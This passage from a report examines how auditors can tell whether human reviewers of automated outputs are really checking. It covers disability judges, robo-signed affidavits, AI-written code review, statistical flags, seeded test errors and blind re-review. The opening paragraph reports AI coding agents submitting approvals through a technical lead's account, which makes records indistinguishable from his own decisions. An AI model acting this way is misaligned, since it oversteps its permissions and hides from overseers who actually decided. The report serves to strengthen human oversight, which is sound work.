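Sometimes the name in the log isn't that of the person who decided. A team of eight may prepare and check cases that their manager then signs. The capacity calculation should then use the whole team's hours, although someone still has to establish which of them examined each case. Shared accounts cause a similar problem. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup where AI coding agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account. Of 263 software changes that passed the review rule, 71 had only such approvals. The lead had made some of the decisions and left others to the agents, but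 the records look the same in both cases.

### What auditors found when they rechecked busy judges

In one of the few precedents of its kind, auditors selected US disability judges for their high volume and then examined their decisions. When the Social Security Administration (SSA) refuses someone disability benefits, the applicant can take the case to an administrative law judge, who considers the evidence independently. These judges don't review decisions made by software. A judge who allows a claim reverses an earlier refusal, so a high allowance rate corresponds to a high override rate, not a high approval rate. As with prescribing alerts, a reviewer can override almost everything without thinking about it.

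In the 2010 fiscal year, judges' totals ranged from one case to 3,620, against a benchmark of 500 to 700, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Workload Trends* (2012). A judge with 3,620 cases would have about 33 minutes for each in a 2,000-hour working year. The SSA estimated that drafting alone should take about four hours for a fully favourable decision. At that rate, drafting 500 decisions would fill the whole year, so judges could meet the SSA's benchmark only if other staff did much of the drafting. The 3,620 cases may also include dismissals, which presumably take less work.

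Volume may also have influenced what judges decided. The SSA estimated that drafting an unfavourable decision took eight hours, twice as long as drafting a fully favourable one. Seven judges told the auditors that colleagues under pressure to meet the benchmark may have allowed more claims because allowances are easier to process. NOSSCR, an organisation of claimants' representatives, reports that 87% of judges in a Government Accountability Office survey called the benchmark too high.

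The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014) identified 44 judges, about 4% of the total, who had completed at least 700 cases and allowed at least 85% of claims in any two years between 2007 and 2013. Auditors reviewed a random sample of 275 of their allowances. The auditors considered 31 properly handled and questioned 216, mostly because the judge had not given a well-supported reason. They couldn't assess the other 28 because records were missing.

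The SSA's own quality reviewers then looked at the 216 questionable cases. They would have let 88 stand, reversed five and sent 108 back to the judge for a new decision. The remaining 15 needed smaller changes. The auditors had questioned 79% of the decisions, but because many cases sent back end in another allowance, they estimated that only 38 of the original 275 claims, or 14%, should have been denied. A badly explained decision is evidence of a poor review, but the result is often still right.

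The same audit puts the 14% figure in context by comparing the 44 judges with all judges. In 2011, the quality reviewers checked a random sample of allowances from across the country and sent back 32% of those by the 44 judges and 17% of those by all judges. About 9% of the 44 judges' allowances failed, meaning they were sent back and then ended in denial or dismissal, compared with about 4% overall. Allowances by these judges, who combined high volume with a high allowance rate, were therefore roughly twice as likely to fail, but more than 90% of them survived.

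Reviews of individual judges found much worse problems. The House Oversight Committee's *Systemic Waste and Abuse at the Social Security Administration* (2014) describes an internal review of 128 randomly selected decisions by David Daugherty, who allowed nearly 99% of claims. Only one of his hearings had lasted longer than five minutes. Reviewers also examined a sample of decisions by Charles Bridges, who allowed 95% of claims, and found that the evidence could not support 60% of them. The committee's staff later read 48 such reviews and found "numerous deficiencies" in every one (House Oversight Committee, *Oversight Report Finds Poor Decision-Making in Disability Program Could Cost Taxpayers Billions*, 2014). The SSA had selected which judges to review, so these reviews can't show how common the problems were.

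Four judges defended their work before the committee. One, Gerald Krafsur, said he had seen the claimants' pain "right in front of me", according to the Observer-Reporter's *Social Security judges rubber-stamp claims*. A judge who meets the applicant has information that a later reader of the file doesn't.

The allowance rate alone has proved a poor guide to errors. *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025), from the SSA Office of the Inspector General, covers the 12 judges with the highest rates in 2023 and the 12 with the lowest, among those with more than 200 cases. The high group allowed 88% to 95% of claims, and nine of the 12 decided fewer cases than their colleagues' average. The SSA's Appeals Council, which reviews judges' decisions, found that the 24 judges' decisions were generally accurate, but it had examined as few as two decisions by one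 of them, so the evidence about some judges is limited. Staff attributed the differences in rates to factors including local health care, the types of work in the area and judges' readings of the evidence. Local conditions can hardly explain the gap between two judges in the same office, however, one of whom allowed 91% of claims and the other 21%.

### Foreclosure affidavits

Around 2010, US mortgage companies faced accusations of "robo-signing". The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* uses the term for a few people signing affidavits and other legal papers in bulk. In September 2010, GMAC Mortgage announced a potential problem with how it had completed court forms and temporarily suspended evictions in 23 states.

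In a foreclosure affidavit, an employee typically swears to facts about the loan, such as how much the borrower owes. Suppose one employee signs 8,000 affidavits in a 160-hour month. That leaves an average of at most 72 seconds to check each loan's records and sign. Even if the stated amount is correct, the employee has sworn to it without checking. High volume is more damaging here than in most reviews because the employee claims to know the facts by signing.

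Bank of America's response reflected this difference between the debt and the affidavit. According to the HUD Office of Inspector General, the US housing department's watchdog, the bank reported in October 2010 that its review of foreclosures had found no problems, but said it would resubmit 102,000 affidavits.

The Federal Reserve and other banking regulators examined individual foreclosure files as part of their reviews and found critical weaknesses in how companies prepared documents and supervised outside firms. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, listed inaccurate affidavits and inadequate staffing and training among the problems. The Federal Reserve testified to the House Financial Services Committee that the companies' internal audits had failed to identify specific weaknesses.

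### When AI writes code faster than people can review it

Software companies now struggle with the volume of code to review because AI tools have made writing it much faster. A developer normally submits each change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, followed a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

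Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The doubled load includes pull requests that no person reviewed. If we count only those that someone reviewed, and assume the percentages start from the same period, the load per reviewer rose to about 1.6 times its earlier level (3.1 × 68/89 ÷ 1.5). The company therefore handled part of the extra volume by leaving some changes without human review.

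The share of pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share with only a silent approval stayed at about 50%. Silent approvals therefore grew from roughly 56% of human reviews to 70%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. We would expect this if people have a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and approve the rest more quickly. But a silent approval can also follow a careful review, because the reviewer may have found nothing wrong or an automated reviewer may already have pointed out the faults.

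The thinner review did not obviously increase mistakes. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and that the growing number of pull requests lowers the share that undo earlier work.

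In open-source projects for AI research, the people who submit the most AI-written code appear to get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that about 80% of pull requests written without detectable AI use had a formal review by another person. The rate was below 30% for developers who operate fleets of AI agents. It was also somewhat lower for other developers' AI-assisted pull requests, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The number of changes one person submits may therefore matter more than whether AI helped to write them.

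*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and only about 16% had a recorded review that involved a human. According to the study, project maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a comment, so some changes with no recorded review may have been reviewed carefully.

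## How much stronger are the signals when combined?

Suppose an auditor finds that a caseworker decided 9,600 cases in a 160-hour month, spent less than a minute on the average case and approved 99% of them. The first two findings are almost the same piece of evidence. Deciding 9,600 cases in 160 hours leaves at most a minute per case on average, so once the auditor knows the volume, the short average adds very little.

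Each figure can still serve as a check on the other. The capacity calculation doesn't rely on the clock, so if both are under a minute, a faulty clock is not the explanation.

Short reviews are stronger evidence of rubber-stamping when the caseload is low. A caseworker who reviews 200 cases a month at 20 seconds each spends little more than an hour a month on them. The caseload can't explain such short reviews, though other duties might.

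A high approval rate and short review times also overlap as signals. Overrides take longer than approvals, so a higher approval rate lowers the average review time. Measuring review times only for approvals removes this effect, but an easy queue would still produce both quick reviews and few overrides.

A second signal adds the most when the innocent explanation for the first doesn't also explain the second. An easy queue can explain quick approvals, but it can't explain why a reviewer spends no longer on hard files than on easy ones. In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), participants spent an average of 54 seconds on simple decisions and 76 seconds on complex ones, and remembered the scenarios about equally well. We would expect attentive reviewers to show a similar difference in time. In Utah, by contrast, de Figueiredo and colleagues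 found only a very weak link between the length of an affidavit and the time a judge spent on it.

Comparing the time a reviewer spends on hard and easy files also avoids penalising people who read fast. But a careful reviewer can spend similar time on both if each long file has one decisive page, or if a colleague summarises the difficult ones.

### Signatures of fading attention

Mitchell and colleagues propose monitoring reviewers for three kinds of pattern, which they call signatures:

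- **Time-based:** reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays constant, or don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex.
- **Override:** the reviewer disagrees with the system less often over time, or as the work becomes more complex.
- **Evidence-seeking:** the reviewer doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise.

The paper tests none of these signatures. It cites earlier research for the time-based and override signatures and presents the evidence-seeking one as a new proposal.

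Review times often fall for a good reason, such as growing familiarity with the task. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people choosing between pairs of posts in a short content moderation task took 31.7 seconds on the first pair, 21.1 on the second and 13.2 on the fifteenth, a drop of 58%. A new reviewer's falling times are therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping until they drop well below those of other reviewers with the same experience.

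If the approval rate stays constant while review times fall, that is some evidence that the cases haven't become easier, because easier cases would normally have raised the rate. But the reviewer may still have become faster through practice. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer never overrides a correct decision. If the reviewer used to catch 80% of the errors and now catches 10%, the approval rate rises from 96% to 99.5%. If the rate stays at 96% while reviews get shorter, the reviewer may have become quicker at finding the same errors. If the rate was near 100% from the start, it had almost no room to rise, so the falling times are the only real signal.

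The evidence for the override signature is weaker than the citation suggests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to about 1.27 million reminders, such as one that a patient was due a vaccine. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

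The clinicians' response was also the opposite of rubber-stamping, since those who received the most reminders ignored the system more. Fatigue may push people towards the easiest action, which is dismissing a reminder in a clinic and approving an output in a review queue. Anthropic's coding study is closer to the review queue, and its testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But those commands were planted errors, and an ordinary override rate would hardly reflect a decline in catching them.

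Nobody appears to have tested the evidence-seeking signature as Mitchell and colleagues describe it, with rising stakes. The closest test is the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where the agent's code had a silent defect in 71 tasks. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of these tasks, but they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35, and they fixed it in 28.

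In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero. Participants did extra checks in about 92% of the tasks in the first round of the experiment and 91% in the second, but the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. A log that recorded only whether someone had looked for more evidence would not have shown this improvement.

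The equivalent for a caseworker is opening the document that could contradict the tool's output. A reviewer who reopens the application form has looked for evidence, but if the tool misread a medical report, the reviewer can find the error only by checking that report. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Reviewers who learn that their employer counts opened documents can open them without reading them.

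The same experiment offers some support for using review time. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. As with the colonoscopies, part of the difference is probably the time people need to deal with a problem once they find it.

### How many flagged reviewers are really rubber-stamping?

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 reviewers: 100 who habitually approve without checking and 900 who are sound. A flag, such as a very short median review time, catches 80 of the 100 rubber-stampers but also picks out 90 of the 900 sound reviewers. Only 80 of the 170 flagged reviewers, or 47%, are rubber-stamping. The flag is right about most people in both groups, but sound reviewers are so much more numerous that wrongly flagging 10% of them produces more false flags than correct ones.

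A second flag of the same quality helps a great deal if it is fully independent. Among the reviewers already flagged, it picks out 64 of the 80 rubber-stampers (80%) and nine of the 90 sound reviewers (10%). Of the 73 reviewers with both flags, 64 (88%) are rubber-stamping. Each flag multiplies the odds that a reviewer is rubber-stamping by 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, so the odds are 1 to 9 before any flag, 8 to 9 after one and 64 to 9 after two.

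A second flag helps much less when the same innocent cause can trigger both. Suppose the second flag is a high approval rate, and many of the 90 sound reviewers had short review times because they handle easy cases. Easy cases can also raise approval rates, so the second flag might pick out 45 of the 90. If it still catches 64 of the rubber-stampers, the share of flagged reviewers who are rubber-stamping rises from 47% to only 59%.

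| Rule for flagging | Rubber-stampers flagged (of 100) | Sound reviewers flagged (of 900) | Share of flagged reviewers who are rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flag alone | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Both flags, independent | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Both flags, correlated | 64 | 45 | 59% |
| Either flag, independent | 96 | 171 | 36% |

The formula that Ghanem uses for software builders and checkers also applies to two flags on a sound reviewer:

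chance of both flags = (chance of the first × chance of the second) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two flags tend to occur together. If the flags are independent, the covariance is zero and the chance that a sound reviewer has both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In the correlated example, 45 of the 900 sound reviewers have both flags, which is 5%, so the covariance is 0.04. An auditor who multiplied the two chances would expect 9 false alarms, but there would be 45.

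The flags need to be independent only within each group of reviewers, the careful ones and the rubber-stampers. Across the whole organisation they should occur together, because rubber-stamping sets off both. To check for independence among careful reviewers, an auditor could count how many reviewers who have passed a direct test of their checking still have both flags.

Requiring both flags misses 36 of the 100 rubber-stampers, compared with 20 for the first flag alone. The result depends heavily on how common rubber-stamping is. If only 2% of reviewers do it, 14% of those with a single flag are rubber-stamping, and if half do, the share is 89%. Organisations rarely know this figure in advance, and the 80% and 10% in the example are invented. An auditor should therefore be wary of software that turns a few log signals into a precise probability that a reviewer is rubber-stamping.

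### Comparing reviewers fairly

Many false flags come from comparing reviewers whose work differs. Hospital statisticians face the same problem when they compare death rates, because some hospitals treat sicker patients. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, describe the usual methods, most of which can be applied to override rates.

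The first adjustment is for case mix. An analyst estimates how likely a typical reviewer would be to override each case, adds up those chances to get an expected number of overrides, and calculates:

adjusted override rate = (observed overrides ÷ expected overrides) × overall override rate

Suppose reviewers in an office override 1% of easy cases, 10% of hard ones and 4% overall. One reviewer handled 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones, and overrode 15 of the 1,000. That raw rate of 1.5% is well below the office's 4%, but a typical reviewer would have overridden only 19 of the same cases (9 easy and 10 hard). The adjusted rate is therefore 15 ÷ 19 × 4%, or about 3.2%.

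Small caseloads need wider limits, because chance affects them more. A funnel plot shows this by placing each reviewer according to the number of cases (n) and the override rate. A horizontal line marks the target rate (p), and curved limits on either side narrow as the number of cases grows:

limits = p ± z × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here z is 1.96 for limits that should contain 95% of reviewers whose true rate is on target, and 3.09 for limits that should contain 99.8%. With a target of 4%, the limits are:

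| Cases reviewed | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% to 9.4% | 0% to 12.6% |
| 400 | 2.1% to 5.9% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| 2,500 | 3.2% to 4.8% | 2.8% to 5.2% |

A reviewer with no overrides in 50 cases is within both sets of limits. An override rate of 1.5% is outside the 95% limits for 400 cases and outside both sets for 2,500 cases. The formula is approximate and works poorly when we expect only a few overrides, as with 50 cases, so it is better to use exact probabilities then.

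Pavlou and colleagues call a poor result outside the 95% limits an alert and one outside the 99.8% limits an alarm. An alert is a reason to raise the matter with the hospital, but it does not mean that something is wrong. An alarm may lead to a review.

Even after adjustment, units usually vary more than chance would produce, often because the adjustment is imperfect. Statisticians call this overdispersion, and ignoring it flags too many units. In data on heart surgery at 41 hospitals, Pavlou and colleagues estimated that the variance was 4.39 times what chance would explain. Correcting for this made the limits about twice as wide and left only two hospitals outside the 95% limits, one of them for doing better than expected. Three methods together identified three unusual hospitals but agreed on only one.

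Wider limits can also hide real problems. If a quarter of an office's reviewers are rubber-stamping, they increase the variation, and the correction then widens the limits. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, found that systematic differences may remain among units inside the limits, so the absence of a flag doesn't show that a reviewer is sound.

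Another method pulls extreme estimates towards the average, most strongly when a reviewer has few cases. In a simplified version, the analyst gives the override rate of a reviewer with n cases a weight of n ÷ (n + 200) and gives the office average the rest. In an office that averages 4%, a reviewer with no overrides in 50 cases gets a weight of 0.2 and an estimated override rate of 3.2%. With no overrides in 1,800 cases, the weight is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.4%. The 200 is invented for this example, and in practice the right figure depends on how much reviewers really differ.

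Testing many people creates false flags even when each test is fair. If an auditor tests 200 sound reviewers at the 5% level, about ten will fail by chance. If the auditor tests three unrelated indicators, about 29 will fail at least one. A much stricter threshold for each reviewer reduces these errors but misses more real outliers. Pavlou and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate instead, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the people flagged. This deals only with chance, and a reviewer who really differs from colleagues may still have a good reason.

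### When the whole team has stopped checking

All these comparisons fail if nobody in the team is checking. Suppose ten caseworkers each approve 99.8% of outputs without reading the files. Their average override rate is 0.2%, so they all sit in the middle of the funnel plot. If an eleventh caseworker joins, reads every file and overrides 4% of outputs, the plot will flag the newcomer. Case-mix adjustment doesn't help, because it calculates the expected number of overrides from the same team's decisions.

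The target on a funnel plot can be an external goal instead of the team's average, according to *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots*. For review work, Ghanem suggests comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. If an independent recheck finds that 5% of outputs are wrong, a team that overrides 0.2% can't be catching more than 4% of the errors. Ghanem goes too far in concluding that a reviewer who never overrides a system with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. The reviewer may have had few cases, or may have examined them all and missed the errors. The reading-time floor is another external standard, because it doesn't depend on how fast colleagues work.

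Comparing reviewers with their own past can reveal a decline that the whole team shares. It can also be more accurate than comparing one person with another. In the programming experiment, participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were informative only when compared with their usual ratings. Overall, participants' gaze settled on fewer points per minute in tasks where they caught the defect, but the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another looked at more points per minute when they caught it. Comparison with the past doesn't help if the reviewer has never checked anything.

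### Four reviewers

The following figures are invented. Four benefit caseworkers review outputs from the same tool. A recheck six months ago found that 5% of the tool's outputs were wrong. At 650 words a minute, the essential text takes at least 12 seconds to read in a simple file and 92 seconds in a complex one. Times are medians for approvals, in minutes and seconds.

| Reviewer | Cases this month | Simple files | Complex files | Complex files six months ago | Override rate | Complex files with evidence opened |
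|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4,000 | 0:09 | 0:11 | 0:12 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Brian | 900 | 0:22 | 1:50 | 2:00 | 4.4% | 88% |
| Carol | 60 | 4:30 | 13:00 | Not yet employed | 0% | 95% |
| Deepak | 500 | 0:50 | 1:05 | 6:10 | 1.0% | 20% |

Anna's row is the most worrying. Her typical reviews are shorter than the reading-time floor, she spends almost no longer on complex files, and she made only four overrides. Her caseload would have allowed 2 minutes 24 seconds per case, so the capacity calculation alone would not have flagged her. The best innocent explanation is that she or a colleague examines the files elsewhere and corrects the errors before she signs them off in batches. The auditor should ask how cases reach her and look for records of that earlier work. If there are no such records, specialists should re-decide a random sample of her approvals.

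Brian is quick, but he slows down for complex files, opens the evidence and overrides nearly as many outputs as the tool gets wrong. He seems to be an experienced caseworker who knows where to find the important information. The override rate alone can't confirm this, because random overrides could produce the same rate. Rechecking his 40 or so overrides would show whether they were right, and rechecking a sample of his approvals would show what he missed.

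Carol has never overridden the tool, which could be due to chance even though it would put her first in a ranking of suspects by approval rate. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors has about a 9% chance of getting through 60 cases without an override, and as a new employee Carol may have received the easiest ones. Her long reviews and opened documents suggest that she is working through the files, although she could still be deferring to the tool after reading them. The next step is to check how her manager allocates cases and to wait for more data. If she reaches 200 ordinary cases without an override, chance will no longer be a plausible explanation.

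Deepak used to spend over six minutes on a complex file and now spends about one, which is below the reading-time floor. He rarely opens the evidence, and he overrides 1% of outputs. This fits a reviewer who has gradually stopped checking, but a software update might also explain all of it. If the tool now makes fewer mistakes and shows a short summary of the evidence on the main screen, reviewers would need less time, open fewer documents and find less to correct. If the error rate has fallen to 1%, Deepak's five overrides could have corrected every error in his 500 cases. At that rate, Anna's caseload would still contain about 40 errors, and her four overrides would have corrected at most a tenth of them. The auditor should find out whether the review times of Deepak's colleagues dropped on the same date as his, and then measure the tool's error rate again.

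## Which tests can show whether reviewers are really checking?

Anna may be letting through nearly 200 mistakes a month or hardly any, and her log doesn't show which. Review times, approval rates and caseloads describe how a reviewer behaves. A claimant needs to know whether the reviewer would catch a wrong output, which can be measured only if someone knows which outputs are wrong.

An organisation can test reviewers by planting errors, having specialists decide some cases again, asking reviewers for their answer before they see the system's, or tracking what happens after the decision. Most of these methods cost far more than reading a log, and all of them can mislead.

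### Planting errors in the queue

A seeded case is a case with a known error that the organisation places in the queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports have done this for years with a system called threat image projection, which many countries require. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then records whether the security officer spots it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that under EU rules, officers at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. At the European airport they studied, officers caught 88% of the projected threats.

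The 88% is a better guide to how often officers find real weapons if the projected images look realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the images. The officers judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% where the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, and 8% where it had added it to a bag. An officer who learns to spot fakes can score well without being good at finding weapons. By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different settings, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much projected images inflate officers' scores, but it is a reason not to treat a score on seeded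 images as the real catch rate.

In an office, the equivalent of the gun on the purse is a benefit file with an odd name, round numbers and none of the usual irrelevant letters. The system's own past mistakes make better material than errors someone invents at a desk. An organisation could proceed as follows:

1. Collect closed cases in which specialists agree that the system was wrong, with each type of error about as common as it is in the system's real output.
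2. Change the names, dates and other identifying details, but keep all the documents, including the useless ones.
3. Prepare as many cases with correct outputs in the same way. Without them, a reviewer who overrides anything that looks like a test would get full marks.
4. Release the cases into the ordinary queue at irregular times.
5. Intercept each decision before it triggers a letter or a payment, and keep the cases out of official statistics and out of any data used to retrain the tool.

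The organisation should plant errors only in closed or invented cases, because an error that a reviewer missed in a live applicant's case would become a real wrong refusal. Anthropic took the same precaution in its coding study, where the dangerous commands would not have run. Testing still makes real applicants wait slightly longer, since 40 test cases at five minutes each take more than three hours of a reviewer's time, and specialists need even longer to prepare them.

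Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss seeded test cases could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Ghanem advises treating the test set as sensitive and rotating it, because people can learn it.

Test results can also go missing. HSToday reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found airports' records of projected threats incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. GAO told the security agency to make airports submit complete results.

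### How much twenty seeded cases can show

Suppose Anna catches 2 of 20 seeded errors. Her observed catch rate is 10%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. If her true rate were at the lower end, she would have a 2.5% chance of catching two or more errors, and if it were at the upper end, she would have a 2.5% chance of catching two or fewer.

| Seeded errors caught | Observed catch rate | 95% range for the true rate |
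|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 9% to 49% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 20 of 200 | 10% | 6% to 15% |

Twenty cases are enough to distinguish Anna from a colleague who catches 16, but not to rank her below one who catches five, because their ranges overlap heavily.

Pooling the results of ten caseworkers gives 200 seeded errors and a much narrower range, but that range applies only to the team, and only if its members are fairly alike. If one caseworker catches all 20 of her seeded errors and the other nine catch none, the team's catch rate is also 10%, although her own rate is 100% and everyone else's is zero.

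### Rare errors are easier to miss

People who search for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport officers show the effect too. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects when targets are rare and are quicker to answer that nothing is there.

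This complicates the approval arithmetic, which treats the catch rate (s) and the system error rate (e) as independent. If the effect carries over to case files, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the tool improves, and their reviews will get shorter. Most of the research is on visual search, in which people look for a shape among other shapes, so the size of the effect in an office is unknown.

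Seeding can also distort the result, because reviewers may become more alert when errors are more common. If a reviewer handles 400 cases a month and the tool is wrong in 1% of them, the queue contains four errors. Adding 20 seeded errors and 20 correct test cases raises the error rate to 5.5% (24 errors in 440 cases). Adding only two of each raises it to about 1.5%, but the organisation then needs ten months to test the reviewer on 20 seeded errors.

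Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this directly. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among offset Ls. In the ordinary trials, 10% of the screens had a T and the students got no feedback. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 extra screens and told the students the answer after each one. For about half the students, the extra screens all had a T and were scattered among the ordinary ones. For the rest, they came in a block in the middle, and only half had a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials than they did without the extra screens. False alarms stayed rare. (*Individual differences* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets also improved detection but did increase false alarms.)

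In a second experiment, the students looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter had appeared in the extra screens. Eye tracking suggested that the students had shifted their attention towards shapes like the ones they kept being shown, but had not inspected more items.

If every seeded case in a benefits office has a missing document, for example, caseworkers may get better at noticing missing documents but not miscalculated income. The catch rate on seeded cases would then overstate how well they catch other errors. It would also overstate how well they checked before the tests began, so the first few results are probably the best evidence of their earlier performance.

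### Deciding a sample again, blind

In a blind re-review, specialists decide a random sample of past cases again without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. Someone first has to remove both from the file, along with any notes or letters that reveal them, and restore the file to its state on the day of the first decision. Otherwise the specialist may judge the case on a document that arrived after that day.

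Unlike seeding, this covers the errors the system really makes. If the specialists check only approvals, they find out what share of the approved outputs were wrong. To estimate the catch rate, they need to check overrides as well:

catch rate = wrong outputs overridden ÷ (wrong outputs overridden + wrong outputs approved)

Suppose an office approved 9,800 outputs and overrode 200. Specialists find that 150 of the overrides were right. They also decide a random sample of 400 approved cases again and find that 16 approvals (4%) were wrong, which suggests about 392 wrong approvals among the 9,800. The estimated catch rate is 150 ÷ (150 + 392), or 28%. Allowing for chance in the sample of approvals, the true rate could be from about 19% to 40%.

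The specialists' own mistakes are a bigger problem than the sample size. If they wrongly disagree with 2% of correct outputs, about eight of the 16 errors they found among the 400 approvals will not be real errors. It is therefore safer to have two specialists decide each case separately and a third settle their disagreements. At 20 minutes a case, checking 400 approvals twice takes about 267 hours.

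The best large example, though only partly blind, is *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. Its insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. HHS OIG took a random sample of 247 eligible refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked the refusals against Medicare's rules, and doctors read the medical records where the answer depended on medical need.

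They estimated that 13.3% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% range from 8.9% to 19.3%. The procedure favoured the insurers, because one doctor could uphold a refusal by finding the treatment unnecessary, but a panel of three had to agree to find it necessary. The experts also saw the insurer's reasons, which may have made them more willing to accept a refusal.

The study shows that re-reading a file can reveal why a decision went wrong, though it did not test how people review automated outputs. In one refused payment, the review failed because the insurer's reviewer overlooked an authorisation that was in the file. In another, no one reviewed the claim because faulty software had not sent it to a person, and the insurer thought the same fault might have affected 163 more.

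Even a perfect re-review can't distinguish an honest mistake from a file that nobody opened, because it measures only results. When the tool is wrong in one case out of a thousand, a sample of 400 will probably contain no errors, so planting errors is the only practical way to see whether reviewers would notice them.

### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

Carol, the new caseworker who took 13 minutes over complex files and never overrode the tool, might have read every page and then deferred to its answer. Seeded cases could show that she fails to correct errors, but not whether she noticed them. To find that out, the organisation has to record her judgement before she sees the tool's answer.

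An office could test reviewers as the experiments on tumour images and face matching did, by having them decide before they see the software's output. The software would pick a random share of cases and hide its output until the reviewer had entered a decision and a reason. The reviewer would then see the output and make the final decision. All other cases would run as usual.

Suppose a team handles 500 cases like this, and the reviewers' first answers differ from the tool's in 60. Specialists decide those 60 again and find that the tool was wrong in 20 and the reviewers in 40. When the reviewers see the tool's output, they correct all 40 of their mistakes but also drop 15 of their 20 correct objections. That leaves five overrides, or 1% of the cases.

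The 1% override rate could have meant that the reviewers were inattentive or that the tool was very good. The test shows that they can recognise at least 20 wrong outputs in 500 cases but let most of them through out of deference to the tool. Deferring improved their decisions overall, correcting 40 and spoiling 15. But the organisation employs them to catch the tool's errors, and it could ask a second person to look at every case where the reviewer's first answer differs from the tool's output.

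If the reviewers had instead kept their 20 correct objections, they would have overridden 4% of the outputs in the test and, say, 1% in ordinary work. Since the software chose the test cases at random, the most likely explanation for the gap would be that the reviewers do not form their own judgement when the answer is already on the screen.

The main weakness of hiding the tool's output is that the test shows what reviewers can do when they have no answer to copy, which may be far better than what they usually do. Reviewers can also agree with the tool without reading anything. If 95% of its outputs are refusals, a reviewer who types "refuse" every time will agree with it in 95% of cases. Specialists should therefore check some of the agreements too.

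Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording the reviewer's view first because this keeps the system's answer from anchoring the reviewer's and gives auditors a record. They also note early evidence that users dislike systems that curb over-reliance. Ghanem cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced over-reliance, but treats as untested the more specific hypothesis that reviewers share more of the machine's blind spots when they see its verdict first. Recording a view first also takes as long as deciding the case from scratch, so few organisations could do it for every case.

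### Appeals and later outcomes

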